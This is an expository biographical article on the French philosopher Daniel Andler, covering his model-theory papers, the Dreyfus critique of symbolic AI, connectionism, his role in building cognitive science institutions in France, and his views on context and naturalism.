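# Daniel Andler: from mathematical logic to French cognitive science

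## From mathematical logic to the question whether machines can think, 1963 to 1984

Daniel Andler (born 1946) is a French philosopher of science who started out as a mathematical logician and later helped to establish cognitive science in France. Cognitive science combines psychology, neuroscience, linguistics, computer science, anthropology and philosophy to study mental capacities such as perception, language and reasoning. According to his own short biography, Andler held the chair of philosophy of science and epistemology at the Sorbonne from 1999 to 2015 and was elected in December 2016 to the Académie des sciences morales et politiques, the Institut de France's academy for philosophy, law, economics and related fields.

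### Education and mathematical posts

Andler finished school in 1963 and spent the next six years at the University of Paris, studying mathematics in the faculty of science and philosophy in the faculty of letters. He took a first degree in mathematics in 1967 and a DEA, the diploma that then led to doctoral research, in 1968. Most of these dates come from Andler's *Academic CV* (2025). In October 1967, at 21, he also became an assistant in mathematics at Orsay, the university's science campus south of Paris. This was a junior teaching post that did not require a doctorate. It became permanent in October 1969, and the university released him the same day to go to Berkeley.

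He stayed at the University of California until 1972, for the first two years as a Harkness Fellow of the Commonwealth Fund of New York. Andler calls the Berkeley of that time the world capital of model theory, with little exaggeration, since Alfred Tarski, one of the founders of the subject, had built up a school of logicians there. Berkeley awarded him the PhD in 1973, and the ProQuest database of dissertations confirms the year and the title, *Models of Uncountable Theories Categorical in Power*. By his own account, he obtained a doctorat d'État from Université Paris 7 two years later. This was the higher French doctorate of the period, a longer piece of work than a PhD and the normal route to a professorship.

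Andler kept up his interest in philosophy, and in 1975 he also took the degree in philosophy teaching at Université Paris 1. But he earned his living teaching mathematics, first at Paris 7, then at Université Paris-Nord from 1974 to 1976, and then at Paris 7 again until 1989.

### Model theory and categoricity

Model theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which structures satisfy a given set of axioms. A structure is a set with some operations or relations on it. The set of axioms is called a theory, and the fixed set of symbols it uses is its language. A model of the theory is any structure in which all the axioms are true. The axioms for vector spaces over the rational numbers, for instance, need symbols for addition and the zero vector, and a separate symbol for multiplying a vector by each rational number. Two models are isomorphic, and count as the same, if one can pair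 off their elements so that all the operations and relations agree.

Kruckman's (2022) university lecture notes, *Stability and Categoricity*, begin with the ideal case, a theory whose axioms determine exactly one model up to isomorphism. The usual axioms for the real numbers do this, but one of them, the completeness axiom, refers to all subsets of the number line. Model theorists mostly work in first-order languages, which can refer to all the elements of a structure but not to all its subsets. In such a language, no theory with an infinite model has only one model up to isomorphism.

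The obstacle has to do with infinite sizes. Two sets have the same size if one can pair off their elements with none left over. By this test there are as many rational numbers as whole numbers. Their size is the smallest infinite one, ℵ0, and sets of that size are countably infinite. Georg Cantor proved that the subsets of any set outnumber its elements, so there is no largest size, and the uncountable sizes run on as ℵ1, ℵ2 and so forth. Now the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem tells us that a first-order theory in a countable language, if it has an infinite model at all, has models of every infinite size. Models of different sizes cannot be isomorphic. The most one can ask is that the theory should have a single model of some given size, and a theory with exactly one model of size κ is categorical in κ. (Older papers speak of categoricity "in power", power being an earlier word for size; hence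 the title of Andler's thesis.)

Vector spaces over the rational numbers fail this test at the countably infinite size and pass it at every uncountable size. Every such space has a basis, a set of vectors from which one can build each vector of the space in exactly one way, as a finite sum of rational multiples. The number of vectors in the basis is the dimension, and two spaces are isomorphic exactly when they have the same dimension. The spaces of dimension 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the space of dimension ℵ0, are all countable, because a countable basis allows only countably many finite sums. So the theory has infinitely many different countable models. An uncountable space must have an uncountable basis, and a basis of uncountable size κ produces exactly κ vectors. The size of an uncountable space therefore fixes its dimension, so the theory has one model of each uncountable size.

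In 1954 Jerzy Łoś noticed that he could find only four patterns of this sort among complete theories in a countable language (a complete theory is one that settles every statement of its language):

- categorical in every infinite size, like the theory of bare infinite sets
- categorical in the uncountable sizes only, like the theory of rational vector spaces
- categorical in ℵ0 only, like the theory of dense orderings without a first or last element
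- categorical in no infinite size, like the complete theory of arithmetic.

He conjectured that there were no others. Michael Morley proved this in his 1962 thesis, showing that if a complete theory in a countable language is categorical in one uncountable size, it is categorical in every uncountable size.

Kruckman finds the method of proof more interesting than the theorem, since Morley derived a great deal about the models' internal structure from categoricity in a single size. In 1966 William Marsh extended this work by introducing strongly minimal sets, infinite sets that no formula can divide into two infinite parts. John Baldwin and Alistair Lachlan used them to give every model of an uncountably categorical theory an abstract dimension, similar in role to the dimension of a vector space. This let them show that such a theory has either one countable model or ℵ0 of them.

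### The papers of 1975

All of this concerns countable languages, but Andler worked on theories whose languages have uncountably many symbols. For a theory T, |T| is the number of its formulas, counting equivalent ones once. Saharon Shelah had already extended Morley's theorem to uncountable languages in 1970, proving that if T is categorical in one size greater than |T|, it is categorical in every such size. This left open how many models of size |T| such a theory could have. Shelah conjectured that if |T| is ℵα, the infinite size at position α in the list, and T is categorical in the next size up, then T has exactly |α| + ℵ0 models of size ℵα.

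The earlier example of vector spaces shows where the formula comes from. If a field of ℵ1 elements replaces the rational numbers, |T| becomes ℵ1, and the spaces with exactly ℵ1 vectors are those of dimension 1, 2, 3 and so on, of dimension ℵ0 and of dimension ℵ1. With a field of size ℵα, the finite dimensions give ℵ0 models and each infinite dimension from ℵ0 up to ℵα gives one more, for a total of |α| + ℵ0. Shelah's conjecture was in effect that every theory of this kind behaves as if its models had dimensions.

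This conjecture prompted Andler's *Semi-minimal theories and categoricity* (1975), published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. The paper defines a class of theories, called semi-minimal, that resemble Marsh's strongly minimal theories in some ways, and describes their models that contain an infinite indiscernible set. A set is indiscernible if any formula true of one finite list of its distinct elements is true of every other such list of the same length; an infinite basis of a vector space is an example. For semi-minimal theories, the method gives simple proofs of the result that Shelah had proved in general and of a conjecture of Morley's about categoricity in |T| itself. Andler claimed only to have thrown some light on Shelah's conjecture about the number of models.

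The second paper came out in *Logique et Analyse* the same year. Philosophie.ch's *Daniel Andler*, a bibliography, gives its printed title as *Finite-Dimensional Models of Categorical Semi-Minimal Theories*, so it belongs to the same investigation. (The CV has slightly different titles for both papers.)

Ten years later, Loveys (1985), in *Certain Weakly Minimal Theories*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Lachlan, wrote that Andler had studied weakly minimal sets in general and that Steven Buechler had since done so more deeply. Shelah had invented these sets, a weaker version of strongly minimal sets, for his extension of Morley's theorem. For each formula, one can cut a weakly minimal set into finitely many pieces so that the formula divides no piece into two infinite parts, whatever parameters one puts into it. The count of models came only with Laskowski (1988), in *Uncountable theories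 that are categorical in a higher power*, which cites both of Andler's papers. Laskowski showed that theories categorical in a higher size do have a natural notion of dimension that determines their models, and derived the number |α| + ℵ0 for all of them except the totally categorical ones.

So Andler contributed a partial result on a problem that other people went on to solve. The two papers and a short announcement in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 1972 are the only mathematical research in his list of publications. His later writing on logic was for students and general readers: lecture notes on set theory and first-order logic, and encyclopaedia articles on Kurt Gödel, Abraham Robinson and model theory.

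### Dreyfus and the case against symbolic AI

Andler's interest in artificial intelligence, which eventually took him out of mathematics, also dates from Berkeley. In a 2024 interview with Florian Forestier for the *Revue politique et parlementaire*, he said he came to the subject through Hubert Dreyfus, a philosophy professor there. Dreyfus had trained at Harvard and spent a year at the École normale supérieure, a small, highly selective school in Paris where many French scholars and scientists study. In France he discovered phenomenology, the philosophical description of experience as people live it, which gave him the basis for a critique of AI. Around 1970 he held a seminar on the subject, with John Searle, John Haugeland and Charles Taylor among the speakers. Andler recalls realizing there that showing a machine cannot think was much harder than he had imagined, and that common-sense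 intuitions were not enough.

The only evidence of the seminar's effect on Andler is his own account, given more than fifty years later. He also remembers the seminar as the origin of Dreyfus's 1972 book. It can be only part of the book's origin, since Dreyfus's criticisms were already circulating by January 1968, when an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote a long rebuttal of them.

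Dreyfus's target was symbolic AI, the early approach in which programs manipulate explicit symbols by rules. The field got its name at a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, where, according to Brey's *Hubert Dreyfus* (2001), its founders presented it as a basic science of intelligence. Andler traces the approach to a few decisions. Alan Turing had replaced the old idea of thinking, which involved a conscious self, with a functional one, in which thinking is the ability to produce a coherent flow of propositions in reasoning or conversation. Herbert Simon and the others at Dartmouth realised that computers could handle any symbols, not just numbers, and then let the symbols stand for notions and operations that a person can consciously grasp and carry out. Later the field gave up, for the time being, on a single all-purpose intelligence and set about automating one task after another, at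 first in "micro-worlds", simplified models of a small domain. The solutions did not carry over to the real world, and researchers turned to expert systems, programs based on rules they had drawn from human specialists.

Turing's step partly explains the lesson Andler took from the seminar. If thinking is a matter of what a system can do, the fact that a machine feels nothing is no objection to the claim that it can think. A critic has to identify something that thinking beings do and show that no set of rules could do it.

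Dreyfus attempted this in *What Computers Can't Do*. He held that symbolic AI depends on four assumptions: that the brain works like a digital computer, that the mind processes bits of information by formal rules, that all knowledge can be expressed in such rules, and that the world consists of facts independent of one another. He rejected all four. Much of his argument concerns relevance. To apply a rule, one has to recognise that it fits the case at hand. One can write a second rule for that, but it needs a third, and sooner or later one must simply see what matters. People can do so, Dreyfus thought, because they have bodies and needs and are already involved in a situation, so some things stand out to them before they start reasoning. A computer has only a store of separate facts, and the more facts it has, the longer it must search for the relevant ones.

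AI researchers resented this. Papert replied in 1968 with *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*. The year before, a chess program from the same university had beaten Dreyfus, who had been scathing about computer chess. Simon's answer was more general. His empirical hypothesis, shared with his colleague Allen Newell, was that a system that manipulates symbols has everything it needs for intelligent action. They sought evidence by building programs and comparing their steps with those of people who thought aloud as they solved problems. A program that failed might only lack knowledge or a better method of search. In a 1973 article, Simon also denied that there is a firm line between well-defined problems and the vague ones of ordinary life. He argued that a solver with a large memory can turn vague problems into well-defined ones bit by bit, without any new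 sort of mechanism.

Simon and Dreyfus disagreed about where problem-solving begins. Simon thought that finding out what is relevant was a further problem for the program, while Dreyfus thought it had to happen before there was any problem to solve. The trouble with micro-worlds supported Dreyfus's view, but the progress of chess programs counted against it. His argument from the regress of rules applies only to machines whose designers have to write the rules. A machine might acquire its skills in some other way, so the argument does not show that no machine can think.

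### The translation and the meeting with Simon

Andler published nothing on AI for more than a decade after the seminar. By his own account, he returned to philosophy in the early 1980s, first to the foundations of mathematics and then to the question whether thought can be mechanised. The first results, both published in 1984, were "La machine universelle", an article for the popular science magazine *Sciences et avenir*, and the French edition of Dreyfus's book, *Intelligence artificielle*, which Flammarion published from the second American edition.

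Andler's CV lists him as co-translator of Dreyfus's *Intelligence artificielle* and author of its preface. The library record gives him a slightly smaller role, listing Rose-Marie Vassallo-Villaneau as translator "avec le concours de" (with the help of) Andler, with the foreword credited jointly to him and Jacques Perriault. The book also contains discussions by Jacques Arsac, Mario Borillo and Jacques Pitrat, who all worked in computing or AI, so French readers got both the critique and a debate about it.

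In the same year Andler met Simon, who had won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1978, and spoke at a conference in Simon's honour at La Grande-Motte. Andler's paper, "L'intelligence artificielle : de qui est-ce l'affaire ?" (roughly, "Whose business is artificial intelligence?"), appeared in the proceedings in 1986. Andler told Forestier that he had criticised the symbolic research programme, which he thought Simon had formulated and defended clearly. He does not say what Simon replied. Over the next few years he debated French specialists, including Pitrat and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia.

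By this time Andler thought that AI had made little progress for a while, and that the question whether machines can think belonged in cognitive science, as part of a wider inquiry into what thinking is. In 1985, while still a lecturer in mathematics, he became deputy director of CREA, a research centre that the École Polytechnique ran jointly with the CNRS, France's national research agency.

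## Building cognitive science in France, from 1985

Jean-Pierre Dupuy, an engineer who had turned to social philosophy, directed CREA, the Centre de recherche en épistémologie appliquée. Until 1987 its research was on self-organisation in living things (how order can arise without a plan or a controller) and on ideas of autonomy in social and political philosophy. Andler, who was deputy director from 1985 to 1993, added cognition. He writes that he formed a Groupe de recherche sur la cognition there in 1988. A table in his CV gives 1985, but the same line also covers his deputy directorship, so 1988 is the more likely date.

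He spent much of his time explaining the new field to outsiders. In July 1985 he surveyed it in a journal of the Académie des sciences. The longer 1986 version came with a discussion whose participants included the mathematicians Jean Dieudonné and Jean Leray. He also wrote a report for the European Science Foundation and nearly a hundred pages for CREA's series questioning "orthodox cognitivism", the doctrine that thinking is computation on symbols.

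### Connectionism

Connectionism, which models cognition with networks of simple units trained on examples, was a new rival to the doctrine. Andler told Forestier that his turning point was a visit to the United States, where he met the psychologist Jay McClelland, who edited the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986) with David Rumelhart. Some connectionists were engineers working on practical problems, such as using sonar to distinguish rocks from mines. Others were psychologists, or neuroscientists who wanted to model the brain. Andler was interested mainly because connectionism offered an account of cognition opposed to the symbolic one.

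Each unit in a network receives numbers from other units. It multiplies each number by the weight of the connection that brought it, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. The first layer of units takes in the data, such as the brightness of each point in an image, and the last layer gives the answer. The network learns to recognise a letter such as A from examples, without anyone writing a rule for it. The weights are arbitrary at first, and after each example a learning procedure adjusts them to bring the answer closer to the correct one. If this works, the network also classifies letters that were not among the examples.

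Such a network stores what it has learned in its weights, and a single weight or unit need not stand for anything a person could name. Andler saw this as the real break with symbolic AI, whose symbols stood for notions people can consciously grasp. Connectionists also avoided Dreyfus's regress of rules, since they did not have to write any.

The idea dated back at least to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of the 1950s, which could learn from examples but had only one layer of adjustable weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, the same Papert who had answered Dreyfus, described the limits of such a machine. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each on or off, and should fire only when exactly one is on. It fires when the weights of the inputs that are on add up to more than a threshold θ. Each weight must be greater than θ, because either input alone has to make the unit fire. With both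 inputs off, the total is 0 and the unit must not fire, so θ cannot be negative. The two weights then add up to more than 2θ, which is at least θ. The unit therefore also fires when both inputs are on, so no choice of weights gives the required behavior.

A layer of units in between solves the problem, but one must then work out which of the middle weights to change, and by how much, when the answer is wrong. Backpropagation is a way to do this. One measures the error E at the output, then works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find the rate ∂E/∂w at which E changes with each weight w. One subtracts a small multiple of that rate from w and repeats the procedure with the next example. This requires units whose output varies smoothly. Most researchers of the 1960s used units that were either on or off, so a tiny change in a weight usually had no effect on the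 error. *Le connexionnisme*, a French account of the field, places the revival some twenty years after the perceptron's fall, when the 1986 volumes appeared and several teams discovered backpropagation at almost the same time.

### LeCun, Hinton and the round table

One of the discoverers was Yann LeCun, then a doctoral student in Paris. Andler recalls that LeCun worked in the office next to his at CREA, in a room assigned to the Laboratoire de dynamique des réseaux of Henri Atlan, a theorist of self-organisation. Andler also recalls that LeCun met Geoffrey Hinton at a round table he had organised in 1985, and that the two then rediscovered backpropagation together. LeCun and Hinton later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio.

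In *Un livre de Yann Le Cun*, a review of LeCun's memoir, Laurent Bloch (2024) describes the laboratory as a marginal group whose members had posts elsewhere, worked in more or less squatted premises and owned one salvaged computer. Such a group could well have borrowed an office at CREA, where Atlan's subject was already being studied. But Bloch does not mention CREA, and the account of the office rests on Andler's memory.

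LeCun confirms that he met Hinton at a conference in France in 1985. He told the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, on the podcast *Machine Learning*, that they met late in the year, but on another occasion he said it was in June. June fits the rest of his story better. He says that Hinton had seen a paper of his in the conference proceedings and, though it was in French, could tell from the mathematics that it was close to backpropagation. The Wikipedia article *Yann LeCun* places his French paper of that year in the proceedings of Cognitiva 85, which was held in Paris on 4–7 June, according to the heading of Paillard's *Contrastes entre les modalités de traitement de l'information* (1985), a talk from the same event.

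So the two men probably met at Cognitiva 85. The sociologist Yves Stourdzé organised that conference as head of a centre for advanced technology, according to Chamak's *Les sciences cognitives en France* (2004). Andler may have run a round table at the conference, or held a separate one while Hinton was in town. LeCun doesn't mention a round table or Andler, and the conference list in Andler's CV begins only in 1987.

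Andler misremembers the history of backpropagation. LeCun had thought of a method around 1982, before he finished engineering school, and the 1985 paper contained a version of it. His procedure sent desired values back to the units in the middle, whereas the later standard method sends rates of change. Hinton was working on the problem separately with Rumelhart and Ronald Williams, and their paper came out in 1986. LeCun and Hinton's collaboration came after the discovery. Hinton invited LeCun to a summer school at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986, sat on his thesis jury (with Jacques Pitrat, Andler's opponent in the debates on symbolic AI) and took him on in Toronto in 1987.

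### Can a network represent structure?

Andler asked what connectionist networks could explain, but did not build them himself. In 1990 alone he published four papers on them, one with the subtitle "à la recherche des bonnes questions" (in search of the right questions). The title of another, "La représentation des structures : un problème pour le connexionnisme" (the representation of structures: a problem for connectionism), names the central difficulty.

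"John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" use the same words but have different meanings. A symbolic program can distinguish them because it stores symbols in an order that shows who loves whom. In a network with one group of units for John, one for Mary and one for loving, both sentences activate the same units, so the difference is lost. One could add separate units for John-as-lover and John-as-loved, and likewise for everyone else, but then nothing connects the two Johns, and the network might learn one sentence and be unable to represent the other.

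In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that nobody understands "John loves Mary" without being able to understand "Mary loves John". They argued that thoughts must have parts that can change places, as sentences do. This left connectionists with a dilemma, because networks without such parts could not explain this fact about people, and networks with them were only a new way of building a symbolic machine. Andler took up the second possibility in a talk at the University of Sussex in April 1990, whose title asked whether connectionist systems were "really just classical ones redescribed".

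Paul Smolensky, who had worked with Rumelhart and McClelland, offered a way out. Let a list of numbers, a vector, stand for each person, and another for each role. To say that John is the lover, multiply every number in John's vector by every number in the lover's vector, which gives a table of products, written **j** ⊗ **l**. The table for Mary as the loved one is **m** ⊗ **b**. The representation of the whole situation is the sum:

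**j** ⊗ **l** + **m** ⊗ **b**

Swapping the two people gives **m** ⊗ **l** + **j** ⊗ **b**, a different pattern over the same units. If the role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, one can also recover the parts. Multiplying the first sum by **l** returns **j**, because the second term vanishes. Fodor objected that in a symbolic machine the parts are really there and affect what happens next, whereas in Smolensky's sum an observer can calculate the parts but the network itself may never produce them.

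Andler pursued the question with Elie Bienenstock, a neuroscientist, and Bernard Laks, a linguist. In 1991 and 1992 they held two workshops at Royaumont, north of Paris, on compositionality, or how the meaning of a whole depends on its parts and their arrangement. Andler also wrote on context, where the comparison favours networks. A unit's response to one input depends on everything else that is active, so a network can treat the same word differently in different contexts without a rule for each case. Speaking to Forestier in 2024, Andler cited Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who still raises the worry about structure, now against deep learning, the successor of connectionism.

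### From Cerisy to CogniSeine

In June 1987 Andler organised a conference called "Approches de la cognition" at Cerisy-la-Salle, a château in Normandy that has long hosted intellectuals for week-long meetings. The conference led to a book, *Introduction aux sciences cognitives*, which Gallimard published in 1992, with an opening chapter by Andler on the sources of the ideas of computation and mental representation. He added a postface for a second edition in 1998 and enlarged the book from 516 pages to 740 in 2004. There was also a Brazilian edition. A second Cerisy conference, in 1990, dealt with philosophy and the human sciences. It led to *Epistémologie et cognition* (1992), which Andler edited with the philosophers Pierre Jacob, Joëlle Proust and François Récanati and the anthropologist Dan Sperber.

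By then the state was paying for cognitive science, and the disciplines were fighting over it. Chamak, a historian and sociologist of science, traced this dispute through the reports that officials commissioned between 1985 and 1995. France had started late. Harvard opened a centre for cognitive studies in 1960, while the first French association in the field dates from 1981. The first CNRS scheme, in 1985, favoured an alliance of computer scientists, linguists and psychologists. In 1989 the research ministry turned to the neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux, who put the brain at the centre and left out AI. The computer scientists protested. The next year the CNRS launched a programme called Cognisciences, with a neurobiologist as director and a computer scientist, Mario Borillo, as chairman of the scientific committee.

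Cognisciences financed seven regional networks, including CogniSeine. Andler says he and the physiologist Alain Berthoz created CogniSeine, on the CNRS's initiative, to coordinate a large share of the teams around Paris. Chamak names only Berthoz among the network's heads. Andler lists himself in his CV as joint head from October 1991 to October 1998. Andler and Chamak agree that the CNRS programme provided the funding until the end of 1994, and that a consortium of the ministry and several research agencies then took over, under Jean-Gabriel Ganascia.

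Networks of this kind brought laboratories together for projects and meetings, but they did not train anyone. To provide training, Andler and the neuroscientist Michel Imbert set up a one-year DEA in cognitive science at the École des hautes études en sciences sociales (EHESS), the École Polytechnique and Université Paris 6. The prose of Andler's CV dates the degree from 1990 to 2004. The CV's tables list him as jointly in charge of it from September 1991 to September 1999 and as a member of its teaching council until August 2004. These dates are compatible if the degree began a year before his formal term, but Andler is the only source for them.

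Andler was also on the founding board of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology from 1990 to 1999. Its first congress met in Leuven in July 1992, and he was the main organiser of the third, in Paris in 1994.

### The Département d'études cognitives

Andler writes in his CV that in 2000 the École normale supérieure asked him to create a department of cognitive studies, the Département d'études cognitives (DEC). He directed it from January 2001 to August 2005. Elsewhere the CV mentions 2006 in connection with the end of this job, but that is when he started his next venture.

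Cognitive science was already familiar at the school. In December 1987 Andler had lectured there on AI in a series run by Jacques Mehler, a psychologist of language who had founded the journal *Cognition* in 1972. Mehler also wrote the part on cognitive psychology for Changeux's report of 1989. The philosophers came from CREA. According to Andler, his old research group formed the first core of the Institut Jean-Nicod, a centre for philosophy of mind, philosophy of language and the social sciences, which soon joined the DEC. Jacob, Proust, Récanati and Sperber worked there. The department's other laboratories have included the psycholinguistics laboratory Mehler founded and groups in neuroscience and perception.

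Having these people in one department was unusual in France. The CogniSeine teams had stayed in the institutions and disciplines that employed them, and Chamak found that competition for money and posts, along with different ways of thinking, repeatedly hindered joint work. The DEC straddled the science and humanities sides of the École normale supérieure. By 2003, Lyon also had a specialised institute, strong in cognitive neuroscience, and Bordeaux opened a centre for applications that August. The DEC stood out for the weight it gave philosophy. Andler now calls it France's leading centre for cognitive science and says it has a worldwide reputation. This is a founder's opinion, but the department does have the combination of disciplines he praises.

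It is harder to say how much of this was Andler's doing. Chamak's history runs to 2003 without mentioning him, CREA or the DEC. This is partly because she worked from reports for the CNRS and the ministry, which give prominence to people who controlled large programmes, such as Changeux, Borillo and Ganascia. Philosophers rarely controlled such programmes. Still, her account makes it difficult to see CogniSeine as the initiative of two men, since the CNRS was financing six other networks at the same time. Dupuy had built CREA before Andler arrived. Mehler had an experimental laboratory and an international journal, and Sperber had developed a theory of communication with Deirdre Wilson that linguists and psychologists were testing in many countries. Andler had no comparable research programme in cognitive science, but he organised the meetings, edited the introductory book, and helped set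 up the degree and then the department. He could also talk to both mathematicians and philosophers.

### The Cogmaster, Compas and a second textbook

In 2004 a full master's degree, the Cogmaster, replaced the DEA. The École normale supérieure ran it with the EHESS and Université Paris-Descartes. Andler was jointly in charge for the first two years and then chaired its scientific committee. In 2025 two programmes replaced the Cogmaster, one at the École normale supérieure and the EHESS and the other under the name Sorbonne-Paris Cité. By 2011 Chamak, in *Dynamique d'un mouvement scientifique et intellectuel aux contours flous*, judged that cognitive science had acquired a stable institutional form, although its boundaries were still vague.

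After leaving the directorship, Andler tried to apply cognitive science in schools. In February 2006 he founded Compas, a think tank within the DEC on education, cognition and new technologies. He ran it until May 2016, and it no longer exists. With Bastien Guerry he edited *Apprendre demain* (2008), on cognitive science and education in the digital age, and in December 2015 Compas helped organise an international conference on how teachers think. Andler also wrote a paper, still unpublished, on why cognitive science is so hard to apply in education and elsewhere.

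He returned to the subject in a new textbook, Collins, Andler and Tallon-Baudry's *La cognition: Du neurone à la société* (2018). Thérèse Collins had been joint director of the Cogmaster since 2014. Andler wrote the 727-page book's opening survey of the field and, with Elena Pasquinelli, a chapter of more than seventy pages on applied cognitive science.

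## Context, norms and naturalism: the philosophical work, 1989 to 2016

In October 1989, while he was deputy director of CREA, Andler gave up teaching mathematics and became professor of philosophy at Université Lille 3, responsible for logic and epistemology. He moved to Nanterre, just outside Paris, in September 1993 and to the Sorbonne in September 1999, where he stayed until he retired in August 2015. At Nanterre he also ran the philosophy department and a centre for the philosophy and history of science. He spent his last year at Nanterre on secondment to the CNRS, and directed CREA from November 1998 to July 1999. These dates come from Andler's CV.

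At the Sorbonne he set up institutions for philosophers of science, as he had for cognitive scientists. In 2003 he founded a learned society, the Société de philosophie des sciences, and was its president until 2009. Its members meet every two years, and have met in France, Switzerland, Belgium, Canada and Morocco. He also created a research unit with the CNRS, Sciences, normes, décision ("sciences, norms, decision"), now called Sciences, normes, démocratie, and directed it from 2013 until he retired.

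In 2002 he published *Philosophie des sciences* with Anne Fagot-Largeault, a philosopher and psychiatrist, and the philosopher of science Bertrand Saint-Sernin. It is a survey in two paperback volumes totalling 1,334 pages, with Brazilian and Mexican editions. Andler alone wrote more than 400 of those pages, in chapters on cognitive processes, the human order and form. His main book, published fourteen years later, is about how the sciences of the mind bear on the study of human society. Its argument depends on an idea about context that he had been working on since the early 1990s.

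### The problem of context

Suppose two guests are finishing dinner when their host looks at the clock and says it is getting late. She may want them to go, or she may be apologising for how long the meal took, or worrying about a daughter who has not come home. If she wants them to go, they should usually get up and thank her. But if one of them has just started to talk about his divorce, it would be unkind of the other to reach for her coat, unless the host has to be at work at five. Most adults cope with such evenings without a list of rules. One could write each of these circumstances into a rule as an exception, but the exceptions have exceptions, and there is no obvious point at which the list would be complete.

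Dreyfus had used this kind of difficulty against symbolic AI. Andler asked what kind of difficulty it was in *Is Context a Problem?* (1993), a paper he presented to the Aristotelian Society, a philosophical society in London. He thought it was a mistake to treat sensitivity to context as an objective property of mental processes that researchers should explain and then simulate on a computer. He later described this as the view of most researchers.

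Andler makes this argument in *The normativity of context* (2000). He starts from the undisputed point that people always perceive, speak, reason and decide in some context, and that the context at least limits what counts as doing so properly. A naturalist can easily accept this. On that view, the context and the limits it sets are facts about the world, and a person who stays within those limits simply has a mind that works properly.

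This is right only if the situation *s* and the task *t* together determine the context, *c* = *f*(*s*, *t*), and the context determines the proper outcome, *o* = *g*(*c*). A program that computed *f* and then *g* would always behave appropriately. Andler denies that either function exists. The facts of the dinner do not determine whether the divorce or the early shift belongs to the context. The guests have to decide what to take into account, and they can decide well or badly. Even then, several responses are open to them, some better than others. Andler concludes that context is irreducibly normative, meaning that one cannot say what the context is without saying what a person ought to take into account. The norm is of its own kind, and he calls it intelligence, though he admits that the word has a bad reputation.

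The lack of a function alone does not prove this. The state of a radioactive atom does not determine when it will decay, and there is nothing normative about that. When several responses are acceptable, a naturalist can also look for a rule that picks out all of them. So the argument also needs the claim that people rightly judge one another's handling of context as better or worse, and that no description of the facts settles those judgements.

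Andler developed this claim in *Context* (2003) through a comparison with ethics. He wrote that moral philosophers have all but given up relying on principles alone. That is an exaggeration, since utilitarians have not, but it fits Jonathan Dancy, the best-known moral particularist. Dancy holds that a consideration in favour of one act may count against another, so no set of principles can replace judgement of the particular case. Andler proposed a milder version, for beliefs as well as morals, in which people use principles together with a sense of what suits the case at hand. Lovas then used Andler's account of context to support Dancy in *The Contextual Nature of Cognition and Dancy's Moral Particularism*. Lovas argued that people bend and break rules when they see fit, and that this looks like a failing only when measured against an ideal that no real inquirer lives up to.

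Andler concluded that dealing with context is a matter of judgement and not of fact. This is more convincing for deciding what to do than for understanding what someone means. *Pragmatic Particularism* (2021) defends a similar view of conversation, on which a hearer works out what a speaker means by looking for the best explanation of her words, using only defeasible and variable principles. But if meaning depends on the speaker's intentions, as this view assumes, there is still a fact about what she meant. The guests may need judgement to tell what their host meant, as a doctor does to make a diagnosis, but they will be right or wrong.

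### Naturalism as a way of working

Andler considers *La Silhouette de l'humain* (2016; "The Human Contour" in his translation) his main achievement. The 574-page book is about what place naturalism should have today. It won the Prix Grammaticakis-Neumann of the Académie des sciences morales et politiques, which elected him a member later that year.

Naturalism here is the view that the methods of the natural sciences can be used to study the human mind and society. Philosophers usually treat it as a doctrine. According to Cova (2016), in *Faut-il être naturaliste ?*, a review of the book by an experimental philosopher, Andler breaks the doctrine down into three theses:

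- nature is all there is
- one can know reality only in the way one knows natural things
- knowledge is itself a natural process.

Andler thinks the other two claims follow from the claim that nature is all there is, and he finds no decisive argument for or against it. Physicists and biologists have explained a great deal, but this does not show that scientists will explain everything. Nobody has given a natural account of rationality and norms that satisfies everyone, but this does not prove that nobody could. Andler also says that naturalism is not an empirical thesis, so there is no point in waiting for evidence to settle the question.

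He therefore stops treating naturalism as a thesis and treats it as an attitude, which he sums up in two rules. The first is "Look first!" and the second is not to take for granted the reigning dualisms, which divide the world into two separate realms. Both the ways of looking and the reigning dualisms change from one period to another. Many chemists around 1800 thought that only living things could make the substances found in them, and a naturalist of the time would have gone to the laboratory to check. Today the looking is mostly scientific, and the reigning dualisms separate the mind from the matter that physicists and biologists study, the natural sciences from the human sciences, and science from philosophy.

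A rule of method is neither true nor false, but one can ask whether it gets results. Andler asks two questions about current research: whether it is promising and making progress, and what kind of thing the mind turns out to be when researchers succeed in explaining part of it in naturalistic terms. He thinks the second question can't be answered in advance, because the idea of nature changes along with the explanations. Biologists who explained life as part of nature, for example, ended up with a richer idea of nature than seventeenth-century physicists had.

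It follows, as Cova notes, that one can reasonably be a naturalist or not. Cova compares this to love, since a person can have good reasons for loving someone without being able to demand that everybody else love them too. But Andler does not extend this tolerance to people who want to shut down naturalistic research or keep it out of public debate. He calls that intellectual irresponsibility, since the research has changed how we understand human beings and led to useful treatments.

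### What the research has achieved

Three of the five chapters examine the research itself. Much of the chapter on cognitive science concerns modularity, the idea that the mind consists partly or wholly of specialised systems, such as one for recognising faces and another for parsing sentences. Jerry Fodor, who gave the idea its modern form in 1983, applied it to perception and language. He thought that deciding what to believe was not modular, because anything a person knows may be relevant, and that cognitive scientists understood almost nothing about how people do it. Cognitive scientists have also had to take account of consciousness, emotion, the body and context. According to a summary of the book signed P. F. in a French database of philosophy of science, Andler finds that this has produced many theories and little agreement.

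He treats neuroscience in a similar way. Reading a brain scan as showing where the mind does something requires assuming that mental functions correspond to distinct places in the brain. Imaging has nonetheless made it seem even more obvious that studying the brain is studying the mind. Andler discusses the objections to imaging and describes discoveries that did not depend on it, including work on vision and on mirror neurons, cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same.

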